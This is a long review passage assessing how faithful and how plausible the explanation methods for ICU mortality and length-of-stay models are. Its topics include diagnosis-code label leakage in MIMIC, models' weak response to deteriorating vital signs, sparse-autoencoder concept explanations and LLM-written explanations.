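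Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that, for graph networks, multiplying attention weights along each path and adding up the paths gives more faithful scores than averaging the weights over layers. This supports using Guo and colleagues' product to measure how information flows, but it doesn't show that the product measures interaction.

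The graph model's weights may still be faithful. It would be easy to run the same tests on it, using equal weights, several random seeds, and removal of the top nodes. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should use attention at all, when other methods exist for that purpose. Integrated gradients is also fast on a network with 47 inputs, so speed is a weak reason to choose attention here.

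### The six physicians

The survey went to six practising ICU physicians in central Texas. They rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral:

| Statements | Mean rating | Description in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two about the patients as a group | Below 3 | Generally disagreed |
| Age and respiratory diagnosis in one patient | 3.33 | Generally agreed |
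| Two adding skin problems and mental disorders for that patient | Similar | Generally agreed |

The six physicians' ratings add up to 20, which gives the mean of 3.33. If all six had chosen "neither agree nor disagree", the total would have been 18. One physician changing from "agree" to "disagree" would therefore have made the mean exactly neutral.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the feedback supports the model's practical usability and indicates that it would be valuable in clinical settings. They went further in an earlier manuscript of *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning*, saying the survey demonstrated that accurate explanations can improve care in practice. The ratings don't support either conclusion, because the physicians were close to neutral about one patient and disagreed with the general patterns. Four of the six wrote that the model could help with staffing and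 resources, but the predictions would be enough for that without any explanation.

The researchers had expected the statement about age and respiratory diagnosis to convince the physicians and the two further statements to make little difference. The similar ratings fit this expectation, but they would also fit if the content of the explanation had no effect on the ratings. A comparison with the EBM's explanation, or with a deliberately wrong one, could have distinguished between these possibilities.

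The physicians' disagreement with the group-level statements deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Those statements concerned interactions between age and diagnoses, and the paper elsewhere presents such interactions as medically sound. Its evidence is a list that matches each of the ten strongest interactions with a published finding. One finding, on body temperature and breathing, comes from rats, and another is that older pedestrians suffer worse injuries in traffic accidents. Almost any two medical variables have some published connection, so finding a match is a much easier test to pass than getting physicians to agree.

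### The case for additive models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that hospitals and courts should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. A post-hoc explanation can't match the model everywhere, because then it would be the model itself. So it must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. She also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate.

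The first argument works best against methods such as LIME, which fit a simpler copy of the model. A Shapley value, if calculated exactly, is instead a correct answer to a narrow question, although readers can easily mistake it for the answer to a broader one. An EBM avoids this difficulty because its terms are the whole calculation. Attention weights don't avoid it, because the lists they multiply and the layers that follow are as opaque as in any neural network. Guo and colleagues call both models intrinsically explainable, but Rudin's argument supports that description only for the EBM.

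One group of researchers tested the claim about accuracy on 35,128 MIMIC-III patients, using data from the first 24 hours to predict death, a stay over three days and a stay over seven days. XGBoost was the best black-box model and the EBM the best interpretable one, and their AUROCs differed by only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points across the three tasks. The EBM also beat a random forest on mortality and on stays over seven days. Cutting the inputs from 465 to 14 hand-picked ones lowered the AUROC of the additive and black-box models by 1.4 to 2.7 points on mortality, so the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of model.

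This is good evidence for tables of summary statistics. It is weaker evidence for raw time series, because the comparison included no recurrent network and Purushotham and colleagues' neural network had outperformed simpler methods on that kind of data. Nobody could read 465 exact curves, so a physician could check only the model with 14 inputs.

The researchers showed some of the curves to medical experts. One objected that physiological systems always interact and that these models ignored this. The 465 inputs form 107,880 possible pairs, and even an EBM with pair terms includes only a few of them.

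The curves also revealed two problems. The probability of a long stay rose with age but dropped sharply after 80, especially for stays over seven days. The researchers suggest that very old patients die early or move to palliative care, the same mixture of outcomes found in Guo and colleagues' data. In the mortality models, the risk of death jumped as the average Glasgow Coma Scale score rose from 13 to 14, although 14 means a more alert patient. When the models instead used the score from the last 144 minutes of the first day, the risk fell steadily as alertness increased, as clinicians would expect. An unsigned attention weight would have shown only that the coma score was important.

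## Diagnosis codes that reveal the outcome, and models that miss deterioration

Guo and colleagues' length-of-stay model gives more attention to respiratory diagnoses than to any other input. The diagnoses in MIMIC are codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing. Trained coders assign them from the signed notes after the patient has left or died. Using these codes to predict outcomes of the same admission is therefore a form of label leakage.

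In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well diagnosis codes alone predict death. They trained three models on 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death, without vital signs, blood tests or medication data. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest. These scores are higher than those of published models that used much more of the record.

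### When each code becomes known

Ramadan and colleagues describe a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and dies after a cardiac arrest several days later. The table adds made-up dates, long-standing diabetes and a decision to stop aggressive treatment:

| Day | What happens | Code | Known at hour 24? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
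| Years earlier | A doctor diagnoses diabetes | Diabetes | Yes |
| 1 | The patient arrives in pain | Unspecified abdominal pain | Yes |
| 2 | A scan shows appendicitis | Appendicitis | No |
| 4 | Blood pressure collapses | Septic shock | No |
| 6 | The heart stops and is restarted | Cardiac arrest | No |
| 6 | Family and doctors choose comfort care | Palliative care | No |
| 7 | The patient dies | – | No |

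After a patient dies, a coder reads the notes and enters the diagnosis codes. MIMIC contains only this final list, without dates, so a model meant to predict at hour 24 receives the code for a later cardiac arrest along with the code for existing diabetes. An early symptom such as abdominal pain may be missing, because coders generally leave out a symptom once a diagnosis explains it. In that case, the model has every complication but not the one acute problem the staff knew about on the first day.

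Some hospital data include a flag for conditions present on admission, but it doesn't solve the problem, because coders assign the flag after they have assigned the codes. This patient's appendicitis was present on admission, but nobody knew about it until day 2. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to go by the time the hospital's system stored each piece of information, and to state in their papers when each type of input becomes available. Codes from earlier admissions are usually safe to use, unless the hospital has since revised them in a billing dispute.

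A set of MIMIC-III records on PhysioNet shows that a safer design is practical. For predictions at 24 hours, the dataset excludes everything recorded after that point in the current admission but keeps data from past admissions. It includes the discharge diagnoses only as outcomes to predict.

### How many studies used the codes

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, selected by citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs. According to the documentation for both databases, these codes are assigned after discharge, and PhysioNet lists MIMIC-IV's diagnosis table under hospital billing information.

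The 40.2% figure applies to well-cited MIMIC studies, not to medical prediction models in general. It counts studies regardless of which codes they used, although a study that took only diabetes and high blood pressure from the codes has a much smaller problem than one that included cardiac arrest. The review did not measure how much accuracy each of the 37 models would lose without the codes.

The same caution applies to the score of 0.976. Some of the codes describe illnesses that doctors knew about when the patient arrived, such as leukemia in relapse, and these are legitimate predictors of death. A second model, trained only on codes from earlier admissions, would help show how much of the score comes from hindsight.

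### Finding the fault in the importance lists

The AUROC alone makes these models look excellent. The lists of their most important inputs show what is wrong:

| Rank | Random forest | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Palliative care | Do-not-resuscitate status |
| 2 | Do-not-resuscitate status | Acute respiratory failure |
| 3 | Septic shock | Cardiac arrest |
| 4 | Acute respiratory failure | Palliative care |

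In the logistic regression, the codes with the highest odds ratios are bleeding around the brain with deep coma (390), cardiac arrest (220), brain death (113) and palliative care (98). An odds ratio of 220 means the code multiplies the odds of death by 220 if all other codes stay the same. A patient with a predicted risk of 2% has odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Adding the cardiac arrest code raises the odds to about 4.5, which is a risk of 82%.

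Anyone who sees brain death near the top of a list of "predictors" of death will realise that the model is useless for prediction. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez had this use of explanations in mind when they looked for spurious correlations. It works here without a sophisticated method, since the logistic regression's odds ratios come directly from its coefficients.

Other items on the lists are harder to judge. A do-not-resuscitate order has the same code whether it was written on day 6 or before the patient arrived, but only the day 6 order is a leak. The logistic regression also gives transient visual loss an odds ratio of 96 and acute sinusitis one of 37, although neither is a usual cause of death. Ramadan and colleagues note that the list includes rare diagnoses that happened to be more common among the patients who died. A strange item can be a sign of too few cases rather than a leak.

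### When the leaked code makes medical sense

Acute respiratory failure ranks second in XGBoost and fourth in the random forest. This is medically plausible, because patients whose lungs fail often die. But the same code can describe a patient who arrived in respiratory failure or one who developed it on day 5, a few hours before death. A prediction made at hour 24 can legitimately use the code only in the first case, because in the second the failure hasn't happened yet.

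An attribution for the second patient could pass all the usual checks. It would be plausible, and because the model did use the code, it would also be faithful and so do well in removal tests. To see the fault, a reader needs the date when somebody first recorded the respiratory failure, and attributions do not include such dates.

So reading explanations catches a leak only if the leaked input looks wrong. If Ramadan and colleagues had left out palliative care, resuscitation status, cardiac arrest and brain death, the random forest's top inputs would have been septic shock, respiratory failure and acidosis. That list looks like a sound model of critical illness, but all three conditions can develop after hour 24, so they could also be leaks.

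### Two explanation studies that used diagnosis codes

Guo and colleagues do not state which admission the codes behind their 18 diagnosis inputs came from, but it was probably the same admission as the ICU stay they studied. They used each patient's first ICU stay, and MIMIC-III consists almost entirely of admissions that included intensive care, so most of these patients should have no earlier admission in the database. Yet 50% of the patients have a respiratory diagnosis and 74% have a circulatory one.

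If the codes come from the same admission, they also cover what happened after hour 48, when the model makes its prediction. A long stay can therefore cause the diagnosis that supposedly predicts it. For example, a patient who spends two weeks on a ventilator may catch pneumonia during that time, which then appears as a respiratory diagnosis. The ICD-9 category for injury and poisoning also includes complications of surgery and medical care, and the category for infectious diseases includes blood infections, which some patients develop in the unit.

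The six most important inputs of the explainable boosting machine are all diagnosis categories, and respiratory diagnosis ranks first in all three of the explanations that Guo and colleagues compare. They regard this as highly consistent. However, all three models had the same inputs, so they would also agree if the respiratory code revealed the outcome.

A leak may not have added much accuracy, since Harutyunyan and colleagues predicted seven-day stays about equally well without diagnosis codes, though with different patients. Retraining the models without the 18 inputs would show how much the codes contributed and which inputs the explanations rank highest when the models use only information known at hour 48.

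For Fan and colleagues' comparison of explanation methods, which also used diagnosis codes, the evidence is less clear. Fan and colleagues refer readers to their code for details of the data, and their toolkit, PyHealth, has several versions of the tasks:

- A length-of-stay task in PyHealth uses the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions from the same visit whose length the model has to predict.
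- One mortality task in PyHealth uses the codes from one visit to predict death at the next, which avoids the problem.
- Another mortality task in PyHealth predicts death in hospital from laboratory results and uses no codes.

The first task clearly leaks the outcome if it is used to predict a current patient's length of stay. But the study combined diagnosis codes with laboratory results, and none of the three tasks does, so they don't show whether the study's models had codes from the same admission. The study's high AUROCs for mortality don't show this either, because it is easy to assign a low risk to patients admitted for minor operations.

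A leak would not invalidate the study's measurements of faithfulness, because an explanation can describe a leaky model accurately. But it could affect how far the results generalise. If one or two codes nearly decide the outcome, most explanation methods should be able to find them. A model that relies on many weak signals is a harder test, and the methods might rank differently on it.

### Inputs that reflect what the staff did

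Some inputs are available in time for the prediction but describe the staff's behaviour more than the patient's body. Examples include measurement masks, test counts and physical restraint, which ranks tenth in importance in Ramadan and colleagues' random forest. Guo and colleagues include the number of vital-sign readings in each two-hour period, which averages about three. The third-strongest interaction in their explainable boosting machine is between the oxygen level at hours 12 to 14 and the number of readings at hours 34 to 36. This interaction has no obvious physiological explanation, but nurses may have taken more readings because they were worried.

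Such signals can be hard to interpret even after an explanation method has identified them. Superficial injury of the cornea ranks 17th by importance in the XGBoost model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such a minor problem when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code may indicate a low risk. But heavily sedated patients on ventilators can injure their corneas because their eyes don't always close fully, so the code could just as well indicate severe illness. A signed attribution such as a SHAP value could show whether the code raises or lowers the predicted risk, but the importance score used for XGBoost has no sign.

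Using signs of staff concern, such as extra tests or new treatment, is not label leakage if they are recorded before the prediction, and they improve accuracy in some hospitals. They become a problem when staff use the model to decide who needs attention, because the prediction then partly reflects their own existing concern. A patient whose decline nobody has noticed may have few extra tests and no new treatment, so these inputs will lower the predicted risk for the patient who most needs an alert. The model has to recognise that patient's danger from vital signs.

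### Testing models on patients who get worse

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested whether mortality models respond to such conditions. They trained models on the 48-hour benchmarks for MIMIC-III and eICU, then made 177,507 artificial test cases from the records of a few MIMIC-III survivors with healthy vital signs.

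Most of the cases come from changing one, two or six vital signs for the whole 48 hours and leaving the rest of the record unchanged. For example, a survivor's respiratory rate might drop dangerously low while the blood pressure and temperature stay healthy. Pias and colleagues counted a case as recognised if the model's predicted risk was above its alarm threshold, which was 0.22 in the main tests.

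They generated another 12 cases, in which the patient deteriorates gradually, by using the gradients of one of their models, an LSTM. Starting from a healthy record $x$ with the label $y$ = survived, they repeatedly changed the vital signs in the direction that increases the model's error:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x),\,y\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Two doctors reviewed all 12 cases and confirmed that each should be rated high risk.

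The table shows the share of cases that three MIMIC-III models recognised. The channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them.

| Test cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vital sign critical | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs critical | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual deterioration | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

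None of the three models responded adequately to a very low respiratory rate, and the two LSTMs also did not respond to low oxygen saturation. The logistic regression can raise its predicted risk at only one end of each vital sign's range, and it lowered the risk in every case where all six vital signs were critically high. Stenwig and colleagues' logistic regression counted a fever of 40.6°C as lowering risk for the same reason.

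A transformer responded better. Its predicted risk rose for both very low and very high systolic blood pressure, but it also missed low respiratory rates and high temperatures. Adding artificial examples of patients who died, or giving the real examples more weight in training, made little difference. The random forest reacted to most vital signs in both databases, while XGBoost and AdaBoost hardly reacted at all.

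Some of the strangest results involved the coma score. The channel-wise LSTM assigned a risk of 0.01 to a patient who opens their eyes and speaks normally but makes no movement, and 0.58 to a patient with the same eye and speech scores but a better movement score. The logistic regression did best on this test, assigning a risk of at least 0.3 to all severe injuries.

### How much weight the test can bear

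The percentages depend on what counts as a correct answer. Pias and colleagues labelled a case as a death if a vital sign stayed in its critical range, and doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases. Many real patients with very high glucose for two days survive, especially if everything else is normal. A model that gives such a patient a 15% risk of death may be right but still fails the test.

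Some of the cases could hardly exist, such as a patient whose diastolic blood pressure is above their systolic. In one coma-score case, the patient speaks normally but neither opens their eyes nor moves. Pias and colleagues also measured how far the cases with several changed vital signs were from the training data. They used the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much values must move to turn one dataset into the other. It was 33.4 for these cases and 12.4 for an ordinary test set. They say this makes poor performance "somewhat expected" but still unacceptable, because the cases represent conditions that could occur in real life.

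The LSTM also had an advantage on the 12 deteriorating cases. For a survivor, the loss grows with the predicted risk of death, so every step of the procedure pushes the record toward values that the LSTM scores as higher risk. The LSTM's average risks on the cases it caught were 0.22 to 0.23, right at the threshold, as expected from a method that moves records toward the model's decision boundary. The fact that it caught eight of the 12 is therefore not good evidence that it detects deterioration better than the other models.

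The results on several vital signs are harder to excuse, because a patient with six critical vital signs for 48 hours is in danger by any reasonable definition. The logistic regression missed nearly all such cases. The pattern across models matters more than the exact percentages. Even when a model has respectable scores on ordinary test data, its predicted risk can stay the same or fall in response to signs that every nurse would act on.

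### Why a faithful explanation does not help here

Glucose and temperature rank among the LSTM's most important inputs, yet the model hardly responds to extreme glucose or to a high temperature. Both results can be true because an importance ranking averages over patients, most of whom have values near the middle of the range. The model may use differences among those values but have learned nothing about the extremes, where it had few examples. A physician who sees glucose near the top of the list could easily assume that the model will respond to a dangerous level.

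Rankings can also conflict for the same model. Oxygen saturation came 15th in the LSTM's importance ranking, which fits the model's weak response when only oxygen changed. But when Pias and colleagues let the gradient procedure change several vital signs at once, it lowered oxygen and temperature, and they concluded that these were top features of the LSTM. Low oxygen may affect the model's predictions mainly when temperature is also low.

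Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation falls from 97% to 80%, but the model's predicted risk stays at 5% because the model ignores oxygen. The correct attribution for oxygen is then zero, and the explanation might list a normal blood pressure and a good coma score as the reasons for the low risk. A physician could take the absence of oxygen from this list to mean that oxygen is not a problem for this patient, when it only means that the model doesn't use oxygen saturation.

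In principle, this fault is easier to catch than a leaked respiratory diagnosis, because an attribution of zero for an oxygen saturation of 80% is medically implausible. In practice, the reader has to notice that the oxygen reading is missing from a list, which is harder than noticing brain death at the top of one. If a hospital shows explanations only with alerts, nobody will see one for a patient the model has missed. Auditors should therefore also look at very sick patients with low predicted risks.

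A direct check is to vary one vital sign across its whole range and plot the predicted risk, as Pias and colleagues did, to see whether the risk rises at the dangerous end. Like removal tests, this check is less reliable when the altered record is unrealistic, so it helps to change related measurements together, such as all three blood pressures. In an additive model without pair terms, each input's curve already shows this response.

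## Explaining predictions by clinical concepts and in written language

An attribution map for a 48-hour model scores thousands of separate readings, but physicians think in terms of conditions such as shock or kidney failure, which show up in several measurements over several hours. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains predictions using such conditions. Other researchers ask a language model to write the explanation as a paragraph. Both approaches make explanations easier to read, but both add a step where general medical knowledge can replace information about the predictor.

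### From internal states to reusable patterns

The Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE) works on a trained prediction model without changing it. The model represents each reading, such as lactate at hour 4, as a list of numbers (64 to 128, depending on the model) that reflects the reading and its context. Yeo and colleagues arrange these lists in a grid that covers 48 hours and, for MIMIC-III, 135 variables. Cells without a measurement stay empty, so no explanation can point to a filled-in value.

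A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active patterns out of a large dictionary. Researchers have used such networks mostly to study language models. TI-SAE's dictionary has 1,280 patterns, which all patients share. The strength of pattern $k$ at hour $t$ is

$$A_k(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_v O_{t,v}\, w_{k,v}\,(H_{t,v}\cdot d_k) + b_k\Bigr),$$

where $H_{t,v}$ is the model's list of numbers for variable $v$, $O_{t,v}$ is the missingness mask, $d_k$ is the direction the pattern looks for in those numbers, and $b_k$ is a constant. The weights $w_{k,v}$ are zero for all but five variables. When the network rebuilds the grid, it uses only the top three.

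Each pattern also gets up to four time windows per patient, the "islands" of the name. A window is a bell curve with a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$:

$$g(t) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

A pattern with a centre at hour 8 and a width of three hours counts fully at hour 8, at 61% at hours 5 and 11, and at 14% at hours 2 and 14. The 1,280 patterns have 5,120 possible windows, and the network keeps 128 of these windows for each patient. It learns all this by rebuilding the grid, without using the model's predictions.

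Yeo and colleagues then train a second, much smaller network, the selector, to find the windows that drive the prediction. Its two training goals are that the selected windows alone reproduce the model's original prediction and that dropping them weakens it.

Finally, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) names each common pattern. It receives the pattern's three main variables, its association with death, and up to 20 example stays, each marked with whether the patient died.

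### A pattern for shock

One pattern that TI-SAE found in a MIMIC-III mortality model combines slow capillary refill, high lactate and the vasopressor phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The language model named it "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia". In the invented patient with a lactate of 4.0 from hour 4, the pattern might be active around hour 8 if the staff had started phenylephrine by then. TI-SAE would show this as one named pattern with a time window, whereas an attribution map would show scattered scores in three rows. A hospital can also look up the other patients who had the same pattern.

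The odds of death were 6.63 times as high in patients with this pattern as in those without it. If 10% of patients without it died, 42% of those with it would have died. The odds ratio describes the patients' outcomes, not how much the pattern changed the model's predictions. The pattern also includes a treatment, so it partly reflects the staff's judgement that the patient was in shock.

Other patterns are less coherent. One for severe acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients were more likely to have acidosis. One for stable circulation gives weight to a heart-failure blood test that was not done in any of the example stays.

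The patterns are tidy partly because the researchers sorted the variables into ten groups, mostly organ systems, and penalised patterns that mix groups. With the penalty, 91.9% of patterns have at least two main variables from the same group, compared with 36.9% without it. But removing the penalty raised the faithfulness score on MIMIC-III mortality from 0.149 to 0.184, so the mixed patterns may describe the network better, even though physicians would find them hard to name.

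Retraining also changes the dictionary. Yeo and colleagues matched patterns between training runs, and 77% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main variables. But the correlation between the paired patterns' strength of response to the same patients was only 0.41. A retrained dictionary would probably contain a similar shock pattern but might flag it in different patients.

Decomposing a model into patterns can also lose information. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) applied ordinary sparse autoencoders to another model of patient records. When the researchers used only data that would have been available in time, the patterns predicted outcomes less well than the model's original internal states, with an AUROC of 0.871 against 0.880 on eICU and 0.836 against 0.914 on MIMIC-IV.

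### Faithfulness on five model types

Yeo and colleagues tested TI-SAE on 28,626 MIMIC-III stays and 46,140 MIMIC-IV stays. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days. They explained five types of model: a Transformer that sorts values into bins, the same Transformer with additional pretraining, and the published designs HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS. The models predicted death and long stays well (AUROC 0.82 to 0.87) but readmission poorly (0.61 to 0.65).

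The faithfulness score is comprehensiveness averaged over several shares of removed readings. The main test replaces a removed reading with the same patient's nearest reading of that variable. Two further tests delete the reading or replace it with the median of all patients. The table compares TI-SAE with integrated gradients (IG), averaged over the tasks and databases:

| Model | Nearest reading: TI-SAE | IG | Deleted: TI-SAE | IG | Median: TI-SAE | IG |
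| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.197 | 0.112 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| Pretrained Transformer | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.049 | 0.118 | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.069 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.015 | 0.106 |

In the main test, TI-SAE had the highest score on four of the five models. With deletion it came first on only two, and with medians it tied with integrated gradients on one model and trailed it on the other four. The median test favours integrated gradients, which used medians as its baseline. Yeo and colleagues prefer to replace removed readings with the nearest reading because this gives the most realistic records. That is a fair reason, but this replacement, like a patient's own average, barely changes a steady variable. The claim that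 TI-SAE is the most faithful method on four of five models holds for only one way of removing readings.

The selector's training goals closely resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so TI-SAE might score well only because it was trained on nearly the same measures used to evaluate it. Yeo and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of selector directly on the model's internal states, without a dictionary. Its score on MIMIC-III mortality was 0.038, compared with 0.149 for TI-SAE, so the dictionary does contribute. The time windows mainly make the patterns readable and add almost nothing to faithfulness. The score without them was 0.145, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector reached 0.155.

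TI-SAE's lead over integrated gradients is smaller for length of stay than for mortality. On the four models where TI-SAE did well overall, each tested on two databases, it beat integrated gradients in all eight comparisons for mortality and in six of eight for stays over seven days. For the plain Transformer on MIMIC-III, TI-SAE scored 0.149 against 0.086 for integrated gradients on mortality, but 0.041 against 0.050 on length of stay.

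TI-SAE probably fails on STraTS because STraTS averages each layer's input and output, whereas most Transformers add them. Yeo and colleagues argue that repeated averaging makes the internal states for different readings too similar for TI-SAE to distinguish. When they replaced the averaging with the usual addition and rescaling and retrained the model, TI-SAE's score on MIMIC-III mortality rose from 0.015 to 0.044. The score for integrated gradients fell from 0.064 to 0.048, which was still slightly higher. A hospital that already runs a model like STraTS would have to change the model it wants to explain to use this remedy.

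### SOFA as the answer key

Yeo and colleagues used the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) to test the plausibility of explanations without asking physicians about every reading. SOFA rates the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and consciousness from 0 to 4 each, with 4 the worst. They computed each organ's score over time and assigned it to the readings it was based on. For example, a mean blood pressure of 55 scores 1 because it is below 70. They then used AUROC to measure how well an explanation ranks readings with a score above zero over those with a score of zero.

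This metric rewards explanations that highlight abnormal values, regardless of how the model used them. A program that highlighted every reading with a SOFA score above zero, without using the model at all, would get a perfect 1.0. Lactate is not part of SOFA, so a lactate of 4 seems to count as a reading an explanation should not highlight.

The test also penalises correct explanations of low-risk predictions. If a model predicts survival because the patient is fully conscious and has normal blood pressure, a faithful explanation should highlight those normal readings, and most physicians would find it plausible. This example suggests that passing the test isn't necessary for plausibility, although Yeo and colleagues call it a necessary but not sufficient condition.

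TI-SAE's SOFA scores averaged 0.54 to 0.61 across the five models, not far above chance. The plain Transformer had both the highest score (0.756, for mortality on MIMIC-III) and the lowest (0.312, for long stays on MIMIC-IV). The lowest score means that TI-SAE mostly ranked normal readings above abnormal ones, yet on that task it was about as faithful as integrated gradients (0.032 against 0.029). The model may recognise patients who will leave soon by their normal values, in which case the explanation is right and SOFA is the wrong standard for judging it.

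SOFA also influenced which layer of the pretrained Transformer Yeo and colleagues used. They chose patterns from the second-earliest layer because those from the earliest had SOFA scores near chance on several tasks. This gave them explanations that look more medical, but the faithfulness score on MIMIC-III mortality was less than half as high (0.091 versus 0.216).

SOFA's designers meant it to describe the complications of critical illness, not to predict outcomes, according to *The SOFA score*, an article on its development and use. Yeo and colleagues used the 1996 version, and a revision called SOFA-2 appeared in 2025. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* (Ono, Uchino and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 134,528 Japanese ICU admissions. Many patients scored higher for consciousness, circulation or breathing under SOFA-2, while kidney scores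 moved in both directions. An explanation checked against SOFA could therefore pass or fail on the same reading depending on the version used. Neither version captures everything about severity. Among patients with the same SOFA-2 total, 9.0% died in the ICU if their old score was at least two points higher than the new one, and 5.0% if it was at least two points lower.

### What the clinicians rated

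Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, rated the names of 30 patterns from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. They saw the same kind of information as the language model that had chosen the names, so they were judging whether each name fitted the data. The ratings are good evidence that the names are reasonable summaries, but they do not show that the prediction model uses those concepts. One criticism was that some names gave a cause, such as "cardiogenic shock" (shock from heart failure), when the three variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

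The clinicians also compared written explanations for 50 patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two accounts of each prediction, both under 150 words. For one it received TI-SAE's top five patterns with their names and descriptions, and for the other the 75 readings that integrated gradients ranked highest. Both times it also received the predicted risk and the full table of the patient's values. A second language model, GPT-4o, judged the same pairs and some variations:

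| Question | Judge | TI-SAE preferred | IG preferred | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which identifies clinical concepts better? | Clinicians | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Which is more useful for deciding next steps? | Clinicians | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Which matches its source analysis better? | Clinicians | 4 | 4 | 42 |
| Which identifies clinical concepts better? | GPT-4o | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Same, without names and descriptions | GPT-4o | 24 | 23 | 3 |
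| Same, with IG readings summarised first | GPT-4o | 11 | 39 | 0 |

(The clinicians' rows show majority votes. In the last row, TI-SAE kept its names, and a language model first grouped the readings from integrated gradients into concepts for that patient.)

TI-SAE's largest win was on the question of which explanation better identified groups of variables that change together, instead of listing single abnormalities. This question suits TI-SAE because only it gave the writer such groups. Its advantage disappeared without the names and descriptions, and integrated gradients won easily when it was given a language model's summary. Much of the preference therefore seems to depend on whether a language model had already turned the numbers into medical terms. Yeo and colleagues correctly reply that only a dictionary shared across patients can base its names on many patients' data, but GPT-4o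 did not prefer such names to a fresh summary.

All four clinicians leaned toward TI-SAE's explanations overall, but they agreed little on the pairs in which those explanations were better. On the question about concepts, their agreement was barely above chance (a Fleiss kappa of 0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yeo and colleagues point out that when two clinicians both stated a preference, they chose the same explanation 68% of the time. But given their shared leaning, they would have agreed about 65% of the time even if they had chosen independently.

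The question about matching the source analysis is narrower than faithfulness, because it concerns only whether the text follows the patterns or scores that the writer received, not whether those reflect the model. The writer could still add claims that were not in the analysis. In one published example, the text lists five patterns behind a 64.6% risk of death: low temperature, kidney injury with acidosis, mechanical ventilation, coma, and a heart-rhythm drug. Its closing sentence adds "hemodynamic instability requiring vasopressors", which is not among the five. The statement is true of the patient, who did receive a vasopressor, but the writer may have taken it from the table of values, despite instructions to use only the model's analysis.

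### A language model that saw only the patient and the risk

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, went further by giving the writer no attributions. They used 2,353 stays from the eICU demo, 8.1% of which ended in death. An XGBoost model used data from the first 24 hours to predict death, with an AUROC of 0.855 on 471 test stays.

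They then chose 38 test stays with low, medium and high predicted risks. They gave each patient's data and predicted risk to a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. The model explained each prediction twice, once from a single prompt and once from four prompts in sequence, for interpreting the data, applying clinical guidelines, considering possible diagnoses and writing the final explanation.

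An automatic audit searched the explanations for words such as "survived" or "expired", which might reveal the patient's real outcome. It flagged one explanation from the single prompt and none from the pipeline. A difference of one in 38 could easily be due to chance, and a word search can miss a paraphrase or flag a harmless sentence.

Only 14 of the 38 patients also had SHAP values, so the main comparison covers those 14:

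| Measure | Single prompt | Pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap with the top three SHAP inputs | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Direction matches the predicted risk | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Use of guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Use of specific patient values | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The overlap is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists from the text and SHAP each have three inputs and share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The study reports 16 patient characteristics and the coma score as candidate inputs. As a rough guide, picking three of the 17 at random would give an average overlap of 0.11. With 14 patients, neither approach's overlap is clearly different from that average.

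Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pipeline made explanations more specific and better grounded in guidelines, but less faithful to the inputs that drove XGBoost's predictions. The gain in guideline use is unsurprising because one of the pipeline's four steps applies guidelines. The researchers recommend checking such explanations against attributions.

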